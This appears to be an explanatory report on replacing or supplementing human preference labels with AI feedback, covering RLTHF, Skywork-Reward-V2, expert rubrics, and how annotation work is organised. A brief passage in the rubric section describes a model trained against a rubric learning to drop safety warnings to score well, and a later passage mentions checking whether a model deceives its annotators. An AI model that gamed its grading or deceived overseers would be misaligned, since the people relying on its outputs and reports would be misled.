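Fitting the formula requires both human and AI labels for thousands of pairs, so the savings come only when a developer reuses it on later data. The formula also reflects GPT-4's weaknesses, and a stronger judge would need human help with different prompts. RewardBench is also a weak guide, since Liu and colleagues found that raising a reward model's score on it from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve the model's results on other tests.

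### Correcting the model's likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with model labels for everything and use people to repair them.

1. A language model labels every pair from written instructions.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label.
3. The developer keeps the best-supported labels and automatically reverses those that the scores contradict most strongly. People judge the next most doubtful pairs.
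4. The developer trains a new reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones. Each human label appears four times, so that the far more numerous model labels do not drown it out.
5. After several rounds, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset.

When humans labeled 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. The table shows how often a model trained on each version of the data beat a supervised baseline.

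| Source of labels | Anthropic data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted correction | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Without the human labels, further rounds left accuracy at about 75%. The same number of human labels improved accuracy much less when the pairs were chosen at random.

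However, the 6% to 7% figure comes from a simulation. Xu and colleagues hired no annotators, and when their method required a human label, they took it from an existing dataset. They had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the Anthropic data and 20% of the summary data. The "human" labels in the simulation were therefore easy for a reward model to predict, and producing them required the full set of original human labels.

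Real annotators would answer less consistently, especially on the doubtful pairs this method selects. A project might need two or three times as many human labels as the paper suggests. It would still save most of the cost, since even 20% of Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons is about 32,000.

### Expanding a small verified set

Liu and colleagues produced the largest published example of people guiding automatic labelling. They trained their Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 26 million comparisons selected from 40 million that were already public.

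Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. Annotators checked these notes and judged a small set of pairs. They used search engines and chatbots but made the final decision themselves. The team used this verified set to find pairs the reward model got wrong and collect more like them. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-verified examples in the prompt, and voted on the final label.

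Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. After that, people made no more judgements. The team trained a second reward model only on the verified data and used both reward models, with help from the language models, to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, together made 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months. The paper gives only an upper bound of 500,000 verified pairs, but the weekly rate implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000. At the reported price of $0.10 to $0.70 each, the human labels cost between $8,000 and $84,000, and each one helped to select more than 200 others.

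The team measured how much people contributed by comparing results with and without them. In the first round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the human-guided data produced a score of 83, compared with 74 to 75 for an automatic version.

Another test varied the help that annotators received.

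| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| Model-written notes as well | 1.1 points |
| Notes, search engines, chatbots and the full protocol | 3.2 points |

The gain for unaided annotators is no larger than the 0.6-point variation between batches of data. Most of the benefit came from people working with AI tools, so the experiment is poor evidence for unaided labelling.

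It is also weak evidence about the newest models, because Liu and colleagues could not afford to run automatic labelling at scale with the best reasoning models of 2025, and the models available in December 2026 are much stronger.

### Grading with an expert's rubric

With a rubric, an expert decides what matters once and a model applies that decision to many answers. The usual score is the weighted share of items that an answer satisfies:

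score = total weight of satisfied items / total weight of all items

Suppose a physician spends an hour writing a ten-item rubric for one medical question. At the earlier rate of $150 an hour and 40% overhead, the rubric costs $210. A model can grade 1,000 answers against it for about $10, assuming one cent each, so each grade costs 22 cents including the rubric. If the physician graded the answers instead, at ten minutes each, the grading would cost $35,000.

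Rubrics also work for things other than text. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model receives a website's code, a record of someone using the site and a list of requirements, and marks each requirement as working, broken or unverifiable. The last option lets the model avoid guessing when the record is inconclusive.

Experts can also leave notes about particular answers. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two answers to each prompt and described any sensitive information an answer leaked or necessary information it left out. A judge model then uses the notes to compare new answers to the same prompt.

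The drawback is that anything the rubric omits has no effect on the score. If the physician forgets to require a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, an answer without one can still earn full marks, and all 1,000 grades contain the same error. Training can make the problem worse, because if another item rewards short answers, the model may learn to drop warnings it used to give. A physician comparing two complete answers could notice the danger even though nobody had listed it.

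The best protection is for the expert to read some of the highest-scoring answers after each round of training, because such gaps are most likely to show in those answers. Once the expert adds the missing item, a model can regrade all 1,000 answers for another $10. Correcting 1,000 human comparisons made under faulty instructions would mean paying for them again.

### Objections to AI feedback

The most important objection is that models pass on their biases. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. A judge model that always overrates confident answers will repeat that mistake in a million labels, and extra votes won't remove it, just as they won't remove a bias that human annotators share.

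Developers can reduce bias by asking narrower questions, combining different models and supplying human-verified examples. These measures worked in the hate-speech and Skywork projects, but the border-control errors persisted through changes of both model and wording. Developers need human labels to discover such errors.

A model may also favour answers that resemble its own. For this reason, Xu and colleagues used Claude to evaluate models trained on GPT labels. Changing the judge helps less with preferences that language models share, such as for longer answers. Human evaluation is a better check, and so far it has mostly supported the model judges. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) spread labels from a small set to a much larger one, and people and a model judge agreed on which was better in all six comparisons between the resulting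 models and the baselines. With one training method, the resulting model beat one trained on 100 times as many original labels. With DPO, which is more sensitive to label errors, the model trained on the larger original set was better.

AI feedback also provides no independent check on values. If one model supplies the preferences and another approves the result, a dataset can be consistent without reflecting what anybody wants. People can address this by writing down the principles a model should apply, as Anthropic did in 2022 for Constitutional AI, an early use of AI feedback. This works well when the AI judge is meant to extend the developer's own judgement. It fails when annotators are supposed to decide on the public's behalf, in Coyne's terms, because predicting the public's answer, even correctly, does not amount to consulting the public.

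AI models judge some tasks better than human annotators do. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that labels from GPT-3.5 were much less accurate on problem-solving than on open questions. In 2025, however, Liu and colleagues considered the best models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code. Their panel of language models beat their best reward model on two tests of correctness but did worse on the other five tests, which were mostly subjective. Replacing human labels with AI labels is therefore easiest to justify where a program or a known answer can confirm the result.

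### Data above human level

If models surpass the best experts, people may no longer be able to provide better examples or recognise better answers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this limit the human-quality ceiling. Until models reach it, developers can improve their data by hiring better experts or copying software people have already built, but after that AI systems would have to create better data than any that exists.

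Forethought, a research organisation, argues that this would slow progress but not stop it. A model can think longer about a problem to produce a better demonstration than usual, then train on the result. It can also practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Experts already build such problems, and models trained on them can outperform any human demonstration.

The essay goes further and argues that progress could keep accelerating, because the slowdown would be about the same at every stage. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. But if checking gets harder as models improve, the slowdown could grow. If the three advances took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

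The essay assumes constant difficulty but offers little direct evidence for it. It notes that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling and that progress there may not have slowed, which would suggest a small effect. The argument is strongest for skills with testable results, because people can recognise a correct proof or a faster program even if they could not have written it. No test can establish how an AI system should treat a grieving user or present a disputed political question. Better reasoning may help with such questions, but developers would still need to ask people what they want.

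### The work that remains for people

For a project that needs 100,000 comparisons, people could make all of them for about $437,500, at $4.38 per judgement and one judgement per pair. The table shows a version in which a model labels every pair. The quantities are assumptions, and the prices are those used earlier.

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write instructions and rubrics | 100 hours | $21,000 |
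| Experts write hard prompts | 200 prompts | $26,250 |
| People make seed comparisons | 5,000 | $21,875 |
| A model labels every pair | 100,000 | $1,000 |
| People audit random pairs | 1,000 | $4,375 |
| Total | | $74,500 |

The all-human project would also need instructions and prompts, so AI feedback saves about 85% of the total cost. Human work still accounts for nearly 99% of the remaining cost, so even free AI labels would barely reduce it further.

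People still have to write the instructions because somebody has to decide what the model should value. Models can write many of the easier prompts, but the hard ones need people who know where a professional's judgement differs from an answer that merely sounds right. The seed comparisons show how to apply the instructions to real cases. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data later.

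An audit needs a random sample, since the model may assign high confidence to its worst mistakes. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert checked a model judge on 320 answers, and a second expert labelled 100 of them. On the main question, the model agreed with the first expert (kappa 0.52) about as well as the two experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.54). *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) used a standard test of whether a model can replace annotators, which needed only three people and 50 items per task.

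Such small samples can show that a model usually agrees with people, but they are poor at finding rare errors. An error that affects one pair in 500 has a 10% chance of appearing among 50 pairs and an 86% chance among 1,000. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites research showing that even the best model judges deviate from human judgement in systematic ways. Where a rare error could do serious harm, people should also examine extra cases of the kind in which it could occur.

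## Is the limit human labour itself or the way data work is organised?

Clearer instructions can remove a large share of annotators' errors without replacing any annotators, and better planning can remove much of the delay. Better organisation does less to reduce cost, because developers still have to pay people for the time they spend reading and thinking.

### Two explanations for the same losses

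One view is that human labour itself is the limit, because people are slow, costly and inconsistent whoever manages them. They need minutes to read two long answers, must be paid for that time, and still disagree about which is better, so even a perfectly run project would have most of the problems of an ordinary one. The other view is that most of the losses come from poor instructions, too little communication, bad tools and unstable jobs, and that the same people would do much better work under better conditions.

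Few people would say that the limit is entirely human labour or entirely the way data work is organised, so the dispute is mainly about how much each contributes. The answer affects how a developer should spend its budget. If labour is the main limit, the developer should use AI feedback wherever it can, but if organisation is, it should first pay someone to write better instructions, train annotators and answer their questions.

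A fair test keeps the people the same, changes one condition of their work and measures how much of the loss goes away:

share of the loss removed = (loss before the change − loss after it) / loss before the change

Suppose a day of training cuts annotators' error rate from 20% to 12%, removing 40% of their errors. Better tools or clearer instructions might remove some of the remaining errors too, so those errors aren't all evidence that human labour is the limit. The 40% is therefore a minimum for what better organisation can remove. This test works best when researchers randomly split one pool of annotators into trained and untrained groups, because people who do a task twice also improve with practice.

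### What alignment researchers said in 2022

In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund held a competition for project ideas, and one winning idea was for an organisation that would produce human data for alignment research. Supporters thought ordinary vendors might neglect such a small market, especially for work that needed unusually capable annotators. Founders who understood the research could also settle many small questions without taking up researchers' time. Grants from the fund's programme allowed two recent graduates to look into starting such an organisation.

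For *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org*, L Rudolf L and Putz (2022) interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, most of them chosen because their work needed human data. They asked what the researchers had already done about their data problems and how long it had taken, because people tend to be polite about a new idea but are less likely to invent past effort.

The best evidence that human labour itself is the limit came from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. It hired annotators through the vendor Surge AI to write prompts that would make a model describe someone getting injured, and to label whether an injury occurred. Redwood found the work somewhat painful but attributed most of the trouble to people being slower and messier than code. It was fairly happy with Surge, although one person at Redwood thought a competitor could, with some difficulty, do better.

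People at OpenAI who had used Surge for WebGPT, an early model that answered questions by browsing the web, gave a different account. Annotators recorded demonstrations of how to research a question and compared pairs of answers. Surge's role was mostly to find the annotators, while OpenAI built the interfaces and managed the project. OpenAI's staff had trouble getting very capable annotators to work steady hours, and a small fraction of the annotators often produced most of the data. They also wished that someone at Surge had understood the project better. Organisational barriers and poor communication probably held the work back more than any lack of technical knowledge at Surge.

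One person at OpenAI estimated that data collection took about 60% of the WebGPT team's effort. The figure hardly changed after weighting effort by talent, so the team was not simply leaving data to its junior members. If better organisation had halved that work, the team would have had 70% of its effort for everything else instead of 40%. That possible gain is large, but it rests on one person's estimate for one project.

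The 60% figure also shows why the two views are hard to separate. It measures researchers' effort, and annotators' slow reading doesn't directly add to that effort, so the figure seems to favour the organisation view. But one OpenAI researcher said that explaining an idea reliably was often more work than doing the task oneself. A better vendor can ask good questions and remember the answers, but researchers still have to decide what they want. Many of those interviewed saw repeated changes to the task as part of the research.

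Another researcher gave evidence for both sides. Their team had just spent a month writing test items, screening annotators and adjusting instructions, and thought an outside organisation could have reduced this a lot, perhaps to a day. The team would have paid about three times its current rate for much better feedback. But the researcher also said the team could run many new experiments if it could copy any of its members a hundred times. That is a shortage of people with the right judgement, which no change in management would fully fix. The researcher had not yet tried Surge, so some of these problems may already have had a solution.

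L Rudolf L and Putz dropped the idea because they found too little demand. No lab described human data as a key obstacle that it would go to great lengths to fix, and labs that had tried Surge were the least likely to do so. Large developers were also building their own teams. Even if the organisation did better than expected, the founders pictured it having only about ten staff after five years.

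A lab may lose months to poor communication and still doubt that an outsider would communicate any better, so weak demand for a new supplier doesn't mean the losses were small or unavoidable. The interviews were also few and informal, and they took place before ChatGPT came out, when the market for human data was far smaller. The researchers often knew about each other's experiences with Surge, so their opinions were not independent.

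### What annotators and buyers report now

Annotators mostly blame the way companies run the work. The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% found their employer's performance measures completely clear. About 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of this group said the targets were often too short for accurate work. Only 15% considered their training highly effective, and at least once a month, 83% received tasks they were not adequately trained for.

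The interviews show how such conditions could damage data. One worker had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On other tasks, the same worker had two hours to get a model to behave badly, and earned nothing if the attempt failed. Paying only for successful attempts gives annotators a reason to submit the easiest failure they can find and to avoid the models that most need testing. A fact checker guessed that 75% of poor or unusable work came from poor instructions, which sometimes went through three or four revisions in quick succession.

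That 75% is one person's guess, and nobody in the study measured the accuracy of the data. The organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. Many respondents rate search results or do other work unlike comparing chatbot answers. The survey is good evidence that these working conditions exist, but workers cannot easily tell how many of their mistakes would remain under better conditions.

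Practitioners who buy or use human data report both kinds of problem. In the Prolific survey of 121 people described earlier, 30% named the limits of human feedback as the biggest bottleneck in their safety and alignment work, 24% named evaluation, 22% gaps in theory and 15% compute. In a question about challenges in general, cost was the least common answer, chosen by about one in six. Bhatia concludes that teams need better systems for managing human expertise, and Prolific sells something close to this.

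The survey is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it might seem. Its category of human feedback limits combined quality, scale and consistency, and all three could be explained either by the limits of human labour or by the way the work is organised. Of the two main obstacles to working with contributors, scarce expertise supports the first explanation and unclear tasks support the second.

Lambert puts more weight on organisation. He writes that vendors are often "supply-limited in their ability to organize humans", which suggests that they run short of capable management before people. This fits a labour market where thousands of applicants are waiting for work. Lambert also thinks that developers have probably spent millions of dollars on datasets that never reached a final model, because few organisations have the time and skill to make full use of them. More careful annotation would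 not prevent that loss, because it occurs on the buyer's side.

### Clearer instructions for the same people

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested how instructions and pay affect annotators' accuracy. They asked 307 people on Prolific to judge whether each of 100 photographed building entrances was barrier-free for a wheelchair user, and randomly gave each person one of three sets of instructions. The vague version said only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. The detailed version ruled out steps, allowed a doorstep of up to two centimetres and required ramps to have a handrail. The incomplete version left out the height limit and the handrail. They also offered some people in each group a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of £4.50.

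| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image | Seconds per correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instructions | 74.9% | 2.56 | 3.42 |
| Detailed instructions | 85.6% | 2.95 | 3.45 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 | 3.16 |
| Bonus for accuracy | 80.1% | 3.14 | 3.92 |

Detailed instructions removed 43% of the errors. People took longer over each image, but the time per correct label hardly changed, so writing the instructions was almost the only extra work for each correct label. The incomplete instructions raised accuracy to only 76.8%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the awkward details a hurried author would leave out.

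The trial probably overstates how much people's judgement improved. Their answers were marked against those of a researcher who had applied the detailed rules, so someone given the vague instructions could lose marks for accepting a ramp without a handrail, a requirement those instructions didn't mention. The improvement in scores is a real gain if annotators are supposed to apply the developer's definition, but it is weak evidence about annotators who are supposed to give their own opinion.

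A larger study, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), found that better instructions did more good than extra checking. In the study, 924 annotators from four vendors and Mechanical Turk outlined surgical instruments in images. The shortest instructions had 168 words, and the longest had 961 words with pictures. At the vendors, experienced staff then checked and corrected the outlines.

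The longest instructions produced much better outlines than the shortest. With the fuller instructions, the vendors' checks made no difference to median quality at two vendors and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. Checkers working from the shortest instructions didn't help much either, presumably because they had to guess the same missing rules as the annotators. Different annotators worked with each version, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so this is weaker evidence than the entrance trial. The researchers also declined to answer vendors' questions about the instructions, whereas in a normal project the answers might have filled some of the gaps in the short version.

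Annotators can help find the missing rules. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (*In Search of Ambiguity*, 2021) first asked crowd workers to look for examples that the instructions didn't settle. The person who had set the task decided how to label some of these examples and added them to the instructions, and other workers then labelled the data more accurately. This method costs little, and it reveals gaps in the instructions before they cause labelling errors.

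These studies used images and simple labels. Instructions may remove a smaller share of errors when annotators compare chatbot answers, because nobody can write a rule for every such choice. The hand-sorted disagreements described earlier suggest that the share would still be substantial, since about two thirds of them came from annotators using different criteria or thresholds.

### Better pay, tools and contact

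Higher pay helps less reliably than clearer instructions. In the entrance trial, the bonus removed only 9% of errors, and people took 27% longer over each image. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports that early studies found pay didn't affect quality, while later ones found that it did when people could improve the work with more effort. Pay seemed to affect moderately engaged workers but not very engaged or very unengaged ones.

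*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, 2015) supports the same distinction with randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk. Bonuses for good work raised quality only on tasks where extra effort could produce a better result, and only when they were large enough for workers to notice. Ho points out that even a flat rate gave workers some incentive, because they expected to lose their pay if they did badly enough.

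By this reasoning, a bonus could help when an annotator has to check a doctor's advice against a reliable source, because checking takes effort that many people would otherwise avoid. It should help little when the annotator is choosing between two poems. Paying for agreement with other annotators would be a poor substitute, because it rewards people for guessing what the majority will say.

Tools can change both the speed and accuracy of annotation. In the Skywork experiment covered earlier, AI tools, search engines and a full protocol made annotators' labels far more useful. Simpler changes may help too. The *PrivacyAlign* researchers ran three pilots with five annotators each. In response, they simplified the instructions, gave people less work at a time, set a minimum length for explanations and added a warning when someone's answers contradicted each other. They didn't measure the effect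 of each change, so it isn't clear which are worth copying.

The value of direct contact with researchers is harder to measure. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year. Seven in-house annotators could message the researchers or meet them on video, while forty at a vendor could communicate with them only through the vendor's representative. Both groups talked to a chatbot that answers from documents. They had to ask questions that were hard for it, find better passages and correct its answers, so more corrections and more varied passages were signs of a useful conversation.

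| Average per conversation | Pilot, vendor | Pilot, in-house | After feedback, vendor | After feedback, in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The two groups did about equally well in the pilot, and the researchers told both that their questions were too easy. Both then improved, the in-house group far more. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the difference to the closer contact.

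Pay may also explain much of the gap. The vendor's annotators earned a fee for each accepted conversation, which gave them a reason to keep conversations short, while the in-house group earned an hourly wage. By their reported times, both groups took roughly nine minutes per question. The in-house annotators corrected 0.92 answers per question and the vendor's 0.71, a much smaller difference than in the totals. The in-house group was also more experienced. Five of its seven members had annotated professionally for at least five years, whereas 16 of the 24 vendor annotators who answered a survey had done so for less than three years.

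Another finding is harder to explain by pay. When the researchers asked annotators to put the steps of the task in order, everyone in the in-house group got it right, but three of the ten vendor annotators who had created more than 100 conversations got it wrong. They still misunderstood the task after all that practice, and apparently nobody had corrected them. The researchers never heard from the vendor's annotators about the quality of the tutorials. They learned what was confusing from the in-house group and used that feedback to improve the tutorials for both groups.

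Regular contact through a vendor can still work. For *SAM 3* (2025), a model that finds and outlines objects in images, the research team met its vendors every week, answered questions about unusual cases in a shared spreadsheet and kept adding such cases to the guidelines. The vendors gave feedback to individual annotators, which the team says reduced repeated errors, though it gives no figures.

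### Applying the test to cost, delay and error

The best experimental support for the organisation view comes from evidence about errors. In the entrance trial, instructions alone removed more than two fifths of the errors, and instructions combined with the bonus removed about half. Some of the remaining errors must come from carelessness or real difficulty. Annotators also share biases, such as a liking for long answers, and clearer rules will help only with the biases that whoever writes the rules has noticed.

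In the earlier five-round project with 50 annotators, labelling took only 2.5 of the 7.5 weeks. The other five went on checking, training the model and revising, which faster annotators could not have shortened. Better management could not have removed all five weeks either, because training a model takes time however well a team is run. The month of preparation that one researcher hoped to reduce to a day would come on top of the 7.5 weeks, but an experienced provider could plausibly save much of that month by keeping tested annotators and ready-made interfaces.

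The labour view is strongest on cost. In the earlier example of a general comparison with one judge, the developer pays $4.38, of which $2.50 is wages for five minutes of work. Eliminating all overhead and discarded data would save only $1.88. Larger savings require less human time, either through better tools that make each judgement faster or through fewer judgements. If clear instructions allowed a team to use one annotator per pair instead of three, the cost would fall by two thirds, more than the team could save by eliminating all overhead and discarded data.

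For specialists, wages make up more of the cost, and good management can do less to reduce it. A cardiologist's hour is expensive because the cardiologist could be treating patients, but better organisation can avoid wasting that hour on an ambiguous question.

None of these experiments varied job security, although instability is one of the main complaints of people who blame the way data work is organised. Median tenure among the surveyed US data workers was one year. This turnover matters a lot if annotators keep improving for months, but hardly at all if they learn a task in a week. Relatively few researchers are in a position to find out which is true. *Data quality for alignment*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 20 to 50 full-time researchers work on improving this kind of data.

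### How secrecy takes away context

Besides not knowing the client, annotators often don't know what the data is for. Social Science Research Council material on hidden data work describes people whose own pictures went into a training dataset without anyone telling them what kind of system it would train. In the US survey, a worker on a Google project could not get a clear answer about what information managers were collecting on annotators or why.

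Missing context affects annotators' judgements. Bhatia gives the example of a cardiologist evaluating a diagnostic model, who needs to know whether doctors will use it for emergency triage or routine screening. Suppose the model flags a heart rhythm that is probably harmless. In an emergency department, the cardiologist may approve of the flag, because missing a dangerous case could kill someone. In routine screening, the same caution could send thousands of healthy people for unnecessary tests. Two cardiologists who assume different settings will disagree, and the developer may record this as label noise even though each is right for the setting they assumed.

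Secrecy also makes bad instructions last longer. Annotators who don't know the purpose of a task may assume that a rule with absurd results has a reason, and so not report it. If every question has to go through a vendor, they also have little reason to ask unless they believe someone will pass the question on and answer it.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Instructions can reveal an unreleased product, and annotators who know the client might favour answers they think it would like. Researchers may also need to hide an experiment's hypothesis so that participants don't try to confirm it. But a developer can withhold its name and still describe the users, the setting and the most harmful kinds of mistake. Telling the cardiologist that "nurses will use this for triage" would settle the question without identifying the company.

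### In-house teams, vendors and shared services

A developer can reduce some of these losses by choosing a different arrangement, but each has its own drawbacks. The shared service in the table is hypothetical, similar to what L Rudolf L and Putz considered.

| | In-house team | Commercial vendor | Shared non-profit service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with researchers | Direct | Usually through a manager | Direct, if the service stays small |
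| Knowledge of the research | High | Varies with the staff assigned | High, if it specialises |
| Finding rare skills quickly | Difficult | Easier | Difficult at first |
| Who pays when there is no work | The developer | Mostly the annotators | Donors |
| Evidence that the service is useful | The developer's own results | Customers return and pay | Weak, unless users pay |

In-house teams do best when the task keeps changing. They can also oversee the quality of a vendor's work. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural model outputs sound to native speakers of 47 languages, held two or three live question sessions a week for expert annotators and one for vendor annotators. It then compared the vendors' work with the experts' labels to find systematic errors.

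Rosenthal and colleagues recommend a similar division, with vendor annotators creating conversations and in-house annotators reviewing and repairing them. In their own data, the vendor's checkers rejected 309 of 800 conversations, and the in-house reviewers accepted 69% of the remaining conversations they examined, so only about 42% of the original work would pass both stages. Each review took 30 to 45 minutes, about as long as the vendor's annotators took to create a conversation. The in-house reviewers may have been harsher on the vendor's work, since they accepted 87% of the conversations created by their own group.

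Vendors improve on an unmanaged crowd. Rädsch and colleagues found that about 20% of the outlines from Mechanical Turk were deliberately careless, while the four vendors produced none and charged less for the same images. The study can't separate the effect of management from that of hiring different people. Large developers also combine in-house teams with outside platforms. L Rudolf L and Putz heard in 2022 that Anthropic was hiring its own data team, but *Decoding Alignment* quotes the company's later statement, in its Claude 3 documentation, that several outside platforms recruit and manage its data workers. The Claude 4 documentation contains a similar statement.

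A shared non-profit service could help small research teams that vendors neglect. It could keep annotators trained in unusual procedures between projects and fund safeguards that customers might not pay for, such as looking for signs that a model is deceiving its annotators. L Rudolf L and Putz nevertheless preferred a company that charged its users. They worried that a non-profit could survive for years without being very useful, whereas a company without satisfied customers would soon close.

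Their interviews also suggest that such a service would have struggled to find enough work. A typical data project needs skills in interface design, operations, machine learning and data analysis, which usually means at least three people. Ought, a research organisation that was willing to hand over its data work, spent about 15 hours a week on it. Three full-time staff would have needed about eight customers of that size, but the founders found only three possible projects. The human data market is much larger now, but vendors still favour well-known customers with large budgets, so a small safety team may need a shared service more than it did in 2022.

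### Alignment experiments that need careful annotators

Good organisation matters most for experiments in which annotators follow a multi-step procedure. A 2022 career review by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, lists several kinds of alignment research that need such work.

- In debate, AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which made the better case. Annotators have to judge whether a criticism really damages an argument.
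- In iterated amplification, people divide a hard question into easier ones, and other people or models answer those. Annotators have to write parts that make sense on their own and add up to an answer.
- In assisted oversight, a person uses one model to judge the output of another. Annotators have to benefit from the help without simply accepting it.
- In adversarial testing, annotators look for inputs that make a model behave badly, as they did for Redwood.

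*PrivacyAlign* contains a small example of assisted oversight. Annotators recorded their own judgement of two actions by an AI agent, then saw an analysis of the actions and could revise their answers. If they had seen the analysis first, they might never have formed an opinion of their own, and the researchers would then have been measuring how persuasive the analysis was.

Errors accumulate in procedures like these. If a task has five steps and annotators carry out each one correctly 90% of the time, only 59% of attempts will be entirely correct. Raising accuracy to 98% per step increases that share to 90%. Delays accumulate too. Five people who each need ten minutes can finish in under an hour if they are all available, but if each handover takes half a working day, the same task takes two days. The view that organisation is the limit is most convincing here, because training and scheduling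 can make so much difference to the result.

Poor work also makes these experiments hard to interpret. If judges in a debate experiment choose the wrong side, the method may have failed, or the judges may have skimmed the arguments. Researchers can't draw conclusions about debate until they know that participants followed the procedure. In ordinary preference data, by contrast, a few careless judgements among thousands mostly average out.

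Some experiments also need rare expertise. In sandwiching, non-experts work with a model that knows more about a subject than they do, and experts check the non-experts' answers. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org* pointed out that Surge had plenty of programmers in 2022 but no real pool of people with medical expertise. Vendors now recruit many doctors, so the market has largely filled that gap. Another commenter wanted tools that would let people interact continuously with a model, instead of sending out a batch and waiting hours for labels. Recruiting more annotators would not provide those tools. The commenter suggested that a new organisation could build them and use annotators from existing vendors.

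Good tools and annotators are not enough if an experiment's purpose is unclear. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety organisation, offered up to $1.2 million for 100 interactive stories with notes on the storyteller's thoughts. Each was to be about 300,000 words long, which L Rudolf L and Putz estimated would take an author at least three months. They turned the project down partly because of the length, but the vague plans for using the stories worried them more. Researchers who worked with datasets had repeatedly told them that a good dataset is surprisingly hard to design and generally requires a clear idea of what the data is for.
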